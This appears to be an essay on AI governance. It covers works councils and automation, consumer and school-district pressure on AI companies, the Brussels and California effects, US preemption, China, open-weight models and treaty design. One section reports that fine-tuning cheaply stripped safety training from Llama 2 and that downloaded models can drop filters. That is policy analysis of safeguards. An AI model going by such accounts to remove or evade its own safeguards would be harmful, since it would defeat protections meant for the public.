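In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) compared how robots affected production workers in plants with and without works councils. They studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. For each type of plant, they matched workers with similar workers elsewhere in the same industry and occupation, and followed the jobs and pay of both groups.

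The arrival of robots made existing production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at plants with a council, but had no such effect at plants without one. Councils also raised the wages of older workers and those in routine manual jobs by about 3.5%, mostly by preventing cuts. The share of staff who received training was normally about 5 percentage points higher at plants with councils, and this gap widened to about 15 points while the robots were being introduced. These plants bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity then grew faster.

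Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes the employer bear some of the cost of displacing people. In the earlier example of a wage premium, a firm replaced a worker paid $30 an hour with a machine that cost $25 an hour, at a loss to society. If a council made the firm cover the $10 an hour that the worker loses by changing jobs, the firm would buy only machines that cost less than $20 an hour. The council could correct the distortion just by defending its members, even if it didn't understand the economics.

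Workers decide whether to form a council, so plants with one may have handled robots differently even without it. Councils also made little difference to retention where replacement workers were hard to find, because employers there already had a reason to keep their staff.

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) compares Italian firms just above and just below 15 employees. Workers can demand representation only in firms with more than 15, and firms close to that size should otherwise be similar. Representation raised the share of firms investing in advanced digital tools, such as data analysis, by 6 percentage points, but had no clear effect on investment in robots. Firms above the threshold also trained staff more, and the make-up of their workforces did not change. The results depended partly on the type of technology and the statistical method.

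Other findings are less favourable. Belloc and colleagues cite German research in which plants with works councils used less digital technology, except where many jobs were physically demanding. Stettes reports in *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils* that the employer-funded German Economic Institute found no evidence that companies with worker representation digitalise more. It is unclear whether representation speeds up or slows down technology adoption. The evidence that representation increases training is more consistent.

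Giving workers seats on company boards does not seem to deter investment either. A German reform in 1994 removed the requirement for worker directors at newly founded stock corporations but kept it for older ones. Simon Jäger and colleagues compared companies founded just before and after the change, and found that worker directors increased capital investment and had no effect on wages.

These studies measure what employers bought and did. If many buyers want machines that are worth retraining people for, manufacturers have a reason to build them, but nobody has traced whether this changes what they design. The robots are also quite unlike an AI agent that can finish an office project alone. Since 2021, German works councils have been able to call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, which should at least help them understand what they are negotiating about.

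### ChatGPT, Claude and the Pentagon

Consumers had their clearest chance to punish and reward AI companies at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over limits on military use and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, according to data from the firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

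The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller. Its daily US users fell 13% that Saturday, but this was mostly the usual weekend dip, since the number was only about 2% lower than on the previous Saturday. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which also uses Sensor Tower's data, reports that uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March at about three times their average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT's uninstalls in April were still 132% higher than a year before (Shopifreaks, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April*, 2026), though the app also had more users than a year before.

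Claude's gains lasted longer than the anger. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated each app's share of daily US chatbot users in monthly briefs. The first, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), covers the first and third months below.

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude reached 16.6% in July and fell to 14.4% in August, when its downloads were 57% below their March high, according to Apptopia. In October it still received 11.7% of visits to chatbot websites worldwide, up from less than 2% a year earlier, as reported in International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

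The Pentagon dispute explains only part of this growth. It accounts well for the sudden jump in March, but poorly for the growth that continued until the summer. 9to5Mac noted that Claude had already entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had also fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% during 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*.

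Many of Claude's new users did not leave ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 65.8% of people who used Claude's app in May also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3% in January. By Apptopia's July estimate, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. OpenAI grew from 900 million weekly users worldwide in February to about 1.2 billion in November. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) put its September sessions at a record 61 billion.

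OpenAI made a concession on the contract but did not change its chatbot. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company would add wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Some OpenAI employees had also objected, so the concession cannot be credited to customers alone.

### When school districts say no

A refusal can be more noticeable when it comes from a large customer. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

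There is no public sign yet that either decision has changed a product. Three months is a short time, and the districts are small customers for OpenAI. Their roughly 1.3 million pupils would make up about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users even if all of them used it, and many can still use it at home.

New York's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. Later that month, OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text and acknowledged teachers' concerns. The tool recognised only 26% of AI-written samples, and OpenAI withdrew it in July. New York had already lifted its ban in May, so the company no longer needed to win the district back.

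A ban also gives developers little guidance unless it includes conditions for lifting it. Without them, a developer's cheapest response is to wait for the school district to lift the ban. A district could instead announce that it will readmit any AI tutor whose pupils do better on a later test taken without AI. Developers would then know what to build, and other districts could adopt the same condition.

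### Why customers have so little influence

Buyers can judge a model's answers, but they usually cannot see how the company designed it, including whether training rewarded it for keeping them talking. Customers had a similar problem in the Pentagon episode. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that OpenAI's deal contained red lines similar to Anthropic's. Customers who left OpenAI over the difference could not read the contracts to find out how large it was.

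Employers who buy workplace tools face a similar problem. In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, Klinova points out that a company can claim its product "augments humans" whether or not it does. The claim would be harder to fake if companies, as Klinova proposes, published independent surveys of the workers who use a system and disclosed whether those workers had a say in its introduction and how they can contest its decisions.

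Estimates of how hard it is to switch chatbots conflict. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 chatbots in six months, and only 17.6% had used just one. Apptopia found that 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps used only one, but it excluded websites and counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month. People evidently try other chatbots easily but settle on one, perhaps because it knows their history or because the others seem much the same.

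Even a well-informed user has little reason to act alone. Suppose ten million people would each value a change in a company's policy at $50, and leaving would be $10 worth of trouble for each of them. If they all left and the company gave in, each would be $40 better off. But someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance that their own departure will change the policy can expect a benefit of only 0.005 cents from leaving, far less than the $10 of trouble. Most people will stay, for the same reason that companies rush in the two-company game.

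A product may harm people who are not its customers. A job applicant does not choose the employer's screening software, and when a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the friend has no subscription to cancel. Where users prefer the harmful version of a product, as with flattering chatbots, the market may even reward it.

Labels, audits and data portability, which lets users take their history to a competitor, would each remove only some of these obstacles.

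| Obstacle | Labels | Audits | Data portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see the design | Help if someone checks them | Help with whatever auditors can measure | No effect |
| Switching is costly | No effect | No effect | Lowers the cost |
| One choice barely counts | No effect | No effect | Makes it cheaper to join others |
| Those harmed are not customers | Help only if buyers care | Help if a regulator or court uses the findings | No effect |

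Labels can change a product even for people who never read them. The United States has required food labels to state trans fat content since 2006, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. The level of these fats in white American adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009, though restaurant bans in some cities may also have contributed. Laboratories can measure trans fat in grams, but a label on chatbot dependence would first need an agreed measure, and then an auditor with access to several months of user data.

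Data portability is easier to introduce, and companies already offer part of it. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) relayed advice to save conversations with ChatGPT's export function before leaving, and Claude had recently added a way to import memories from other chatbots. Portability helps people leave a company they dislike, but it equally helps them move to a chatbot that flatters them more.

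### Whose goal does a boycott support?

People who left ChatGPT in March were supporting limits that Anthropic had chosen alone. Nobody had asked the other users, and many would have disagreed. In an Ipsos poll cited by EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, 56% of American consumers wanted brands to stay neutral on political issues. People who never used the product also can't join a boycott of it, even if an army might use it to watch or attack them. Opponents of Anthropic's limits could have organised a boycott too, and the larger or richer group would have had more influence, regardless of whether its case was better.

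The Writers Guild has a better claim to speak for others, because its members elect their leaders and vote on the contract. But it represents only writers, and audiences or film editors might want something else. The school districts answer to an elected mayor in New York and an elected board in Los Angeles, so their limits come closest to a collectively agreed goal. But those limits have had the least visible effect on products.

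A boycott could help enforce a goal that a wider public had agreed on. If a citizens' assembly decided that chatbots must not message lonely users to bring them back, and auditors published which companies' chatbots did, customers could leave those companies without each having to decide what the rule should be. They would also be more likely to leave at the same time.

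## Can one country keep its rules when others compete?

A government that turns a rule from a citizens' assembly into law might worry that AI companies will leave, or that foreign rivals will overtake those that stay. There are two opposite predictions about what would happen.

One prediction is a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract or keep companies. For example, Delaware made it harder in 2025 for shareholders to sue a company's controlling owners, because Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas and other companies were considering leaving. The opposite prediction is that a large market's strict rules spread, because companies want to sell there and making a separate version for other markets costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU has its main institutions.

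Both predictions can be right, but about different rules. Delaware's company law applies to companies that register there, so they can escape it by registering elsewhere. A law on products applies to whatever people in a territory use, so a company can escape it only by giving up those customers. Rules on AI training, like Delaware's law, may be easy to escape, in this case by training elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI in a British court of infringing its copyright by training an image generator on its pictures, but dropped that claim in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

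### When a market's rules spread

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect:

- **A large market.** The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers, too many for most companies to give up.
- **The capacity to regulate.** Authorities need enough expertise and power to enforce their rules. The AI Act allows large fines, but only one of its standards is finished.
- **Strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell the same product elsewhere.
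- **Targets that cannot move.** Consumers mostly stay where they are, while money and head offices can leave.
- **Products that are hard to divide.** One version for the whole world has to be cheaper than a separate version for the strict market.

The last condition works as it does for a government contract. A company will change the product for everyone if doing so would lose it less money in other markets than a separate version would cost. But the company can also leave the market. Suppose it earns $300 million in the EU, and a new EU rule would cost it $50 million in development. It would still have $250 million after that expense, so it will leave only if the worldwide change and the separate version would each cost it more than a further $250 million.

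Some parts of an AI product are much easier to vary by country than others. A company can give European users different settings for almost nothing, but training a second frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule about training data is therefore more likely to spread beyond the country that made it than one about break reminders. But a single model can also respond differently depending on the user's language. Evaluators at NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an older model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

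### What companies did in Europe

In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast its influence in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They thought companies, particularly large American ones with high-risk systems, were likely to apply parts of the EU's AI rules outside Europe. They also thought other governments were likely to copy parts of the rules, and they expected the EU to have more influence than the United States or China.

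Companies have since responded to European rules in several ways.

| Response | Case | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changed worldwide | OpenAI let all ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training (April 2023) | Data protection |
| Made separately for Europe | TikTok and Meta let European users turn off personalised feeds (August 2023) | Online platforms |
| Delayed | Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU two months after most other countries (July 2023) | Data protection |
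| Delayed | Apple's AI features reached European iPhones five months after American ones (March 2025) | Competition |
| Withheld | Meta's licence for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU (September 2024) | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |

OpenAI's change looks most like a Brussels effect. Italy's data regulator had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. It gave users everywhere the new setting three days before it restored the service there. OpenAI said it had worked on the setting for months and that Italy was not the reason for introducing it, so the ban may have affected only the timing. The company also made some changes only for Europe, including a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

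None of these cases tests the forecast for the AI Act, because the companies were mostly responding to older or different laws. The high-risk rules, which were central to the forecast, do not apply until December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and they spread beyond Europe almost automatically. A company that tests a model for European regulators has usually tested the model it sells everywhere, though the test does not oblige it to change the model.

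Other governments have copied the EU less than Siegmann and Anderljung might have hoped. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on high-risk ones. Colorado adopted a similar category in 2024 but replaced its law two years later. The EU itself has retreated, abandoning a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 and then postponing its high-risk rules. The postponement was partly due to the late standards, but also to pressure to compete with the United States, as one would expect in a race to the bottom.

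### California against Washington

American states face the same choice between imposing strict rules and keeping companies that can move elsewhere. California's influence is older than AI. Car makers have long built to its emission limits because it is a huge market and other states can adopt the same limits. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect.

California has similar advantages in AI. New York largely copied SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and Illinois has passed its own law for the largest developers. A chatbot company cannot escape California's child-protection law by moving to Texas if it still serves Californian children. But it could use customers' locations to offer the stricter version of its chatbot only in California.

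The federal government can stop this influence by overriding state law, which American lawyers call preemption. House Republicans tried this first in 2025, proposing to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, because under the US Constitution only a statute, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorised can do that.

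The first target was Colorado, whose 2024 law would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk that AI discriminates in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would in effect force companies to consider race and sex, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

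Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. According to Addicting Info, companies will instead have to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, explain any adverse result within 30 days and offer human review where "commercially reasonable". A rejected applicant will learn more than before, but the developer has less reason to build a fairer tool. Industry had fought the original law from the start, so the federal lawsuit was not the only pressure on the state to replace it.

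In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) treated both the task force and the commission's theory as untested in court at the end of November.

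The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their first draft in June. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of laws such as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast, states could still protect minors and set conditions on what they buy.

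In November Trahan called for a "floor" instead, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. A federal law requiring companies to report serious incidents within seven days, for example, would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. Companies would still have to meet New York's deadline, and might find it simplest to do so for every incident. It would be harder to decide which law is weaker if a state's law were stricter than the federal one about deadlines but looser about audits.

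*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. This improves the chances of a federal floor for AI rules, but Trump can still veto it. A company planning a product for 2027 therefore has to assume the state laws will stay in force.

### Does China rule out restraint?

Many limits on AI in the United States are unlikely to help China win, though opponents of regulation often argue that any limit would. A rule against chatbots messaging lonely users, for example, would not delay military or scientific AI, and a Chinese company that sold a chatbot to Americans would have to obey it too. The argument is much stronger against limits on military AI or on using AI to improve AI.

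China also regulates its own companies, though arguments about competition with China tend to assume otherwise. Since 2022 Chinese law has let people turn off personalised recommendations, an option that European users of TikTok got more than a year later. Developers of public chatbots have had to pass security assessments since 2023 and label AI-generated content since September 2025. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots with humanlike personalities. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited companies from making dependence a design goal.

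An authoritarian government sets China's AI rules, partly to censor, so they are poor evidence of collectively agreed goals. But they show that companies can obey detailed rules and remain competitive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

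In the race model from 2013, a leader can be more cautious if its lead is larger. The coding result suggests that America's lead is small, but other tests suggest a larger one. Government evaluators gave the previous model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that K3 failed to run its own code in any of them, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Opus 5.5, less than three weeks after K3.1 Pro came out.

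The gap in computing power is wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. American export controls on advanced chips help maintain this gap. Computing power matters most for the research that worries people who fear a race, because companies need it to run experiments as well as to train models.

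A lead is worth less if rivals can copy it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted Nvidia chips. If Kratsios is right, a pause by Anthropic would also slow Moonshot somewhat, because it would have less to copy. The article suggests that such copying might also explain why K3 is weak at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, in which case an American safeguard would have unintentionally limited a Chinese model.

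The rivalry is therefore a reason for better security and for limits that cover both countries. It would be a reason for refusing all regulation only if every rule reduced the United States' lead, and most of the goals discussed so far would reduce it little or not at all.

### Models that anyone can download

Rules are easiest to enforce when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can change the model, switch it off or block a user. Some companies, including Moonshot, publish their models' weights, which other people can download, run and modify. A regulator in London or Sacramento then cannot rely on any one company to correct every copy.

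Before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quoted the company as saying it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a public release.

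| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, so a company that wants to sell a good coding model can remove only part of its hacking skill. Moonshot's restraint was a fairly small commercial sacrifice, because the model kept its coding scores and lost only a few points on a test that few paying customers care about.

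Later users can undo some safeguards more easily than others.

| Safeguard | On the developer's computers | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks dangerous requests | The developer runs and updates it | The user can leave it out |
| Training to refuse such requests | Users can try to talk the model round | More training can remove it cheaply |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Users cannot add the data | A user must find the data and train on it |
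| Withdrawal of the model | Possible | Existing copies remain |

In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. It is harder to add knowledge that was left out of a model's training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained small models without text about biological threats, then tried to teach it to them. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though they could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Nobody has published a similar test of K3.1 Pro, and a model that already solves 81% of the tasks needs much less help to relearn the rest.

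National rules still reach many uses of downloadable models. K3.1 Pro, one such model, has almost 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so most people will use it through a hosting company that a regulator can find. A business that turns it into a companion app also has to obey the laws of the countries where it sells the app. A criminal group with its own servers can ignore those laws, so downloadable models weaken rules against misuse far more than rules on commercial products.

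The developer's own government can act before a release, but export rules can't recall a model's weights once a company has published them. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. Moonshot must have started its data removal before the proposal, but it may have known what officials were planning.

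### Making an agreement worth joining

If an AI release in one country can make another country's safeguards fail, countries have a reason to agree on common safeguards, but also a reason to leave the restrictions to others. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, solved this problem unusually well.

The treaty required its members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to stop selling CFCs to them. Later they had to refuse products from those countries that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers.

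Suppose a country would lose T if it could not trade in these products with anyone, that members account for a share m of this trade, and that compliance costs c. Leaving aside the benefit to the ozone layer, it gains by joining if

m × T > c

If T is $8 billion and c is $3 billion, the country should join once members account for more than 37.5% of the trade. Each new member raises that share and gives the countries still outside more reason to join, so a treaty that reaches this point can keep growing. The protocol also reduced c for poorer countries by giving them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually followed.

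The Montreal Protocol had other advantages that AI lacks. The US government estimated that protecting the ozone layer would save Americans far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. A few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes. Inspectors could test a refrigerator for CFCs, but nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer skipped a safety test.

Access to advanced chips is one comparable source of leverage in AI, because very few companies can make them. The United States already denies China the best ones. A country could end the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining, but China cannot regain access to chips by adopting safety rules. A group of countries could offer chips and access to their markets to any country that accepted inspections of its largest training runs. Such an offer is unlikely for now, because the United States would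 have to sell China the chips that maintain the American lead.

### Manchester and Geneva

Britain's current proposal relies on persuasion. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) listed four guardrails:

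- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham described the guardrails to members of parliament as the start of a conversation. The guardrails drew on talks with AI companies and advice from the government's AI Security Institute, and they echo a parliamentary committee's report. An agreement among elected governments could arguably be called collective, but the public has had no direct part so far. The guardrails focus on safety and control, and do not mention dependence or workers' skills.

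California's law and the companies' own promises already cover most of what the second and third guardrails require, so governments could probably agree on them. The fourth could divide the G20. Burnham told parliament that developers should keep models from bad actors. That is hard to reconcile with publishing weights that anyone can download, which is partly how China's leading companies compete.

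The announcement does not specify what a country would lose by staying out. Britain has not set an example at home either, because it will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States, by contrast, had banned most spray cans with CFCs nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

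Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further, but slowly. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution favouring international controls, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The chair of the CCW committee proposed negotiations to produce a draft treaty by 2028.

The 128 members of a convention on conventional weapons reached a weaker decision in Geneva on 21 November. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Most wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the members agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", wording used because some countries objected to "negotiate". In the talks, they are supposed to work out which weapons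 to forbid and which to regulate.

| | Montreal Protocol | Manchester Compact | UN decision on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding since 1989 | Proposal | Mandate for two years of talks |
| What a country loses by staying out | Trade with members | Nothing announced | Nothing |
| How others can check compliance | Production and trade figures, tests of products | Independent experts, with details to follow | Undecided |

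Countries that want a stricter weapons treaty could leave the consensus forum and write one without the reluctant powers. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the treaty. All five border Russia and concluded that they could no longer give up a weapon that Russia had kept.
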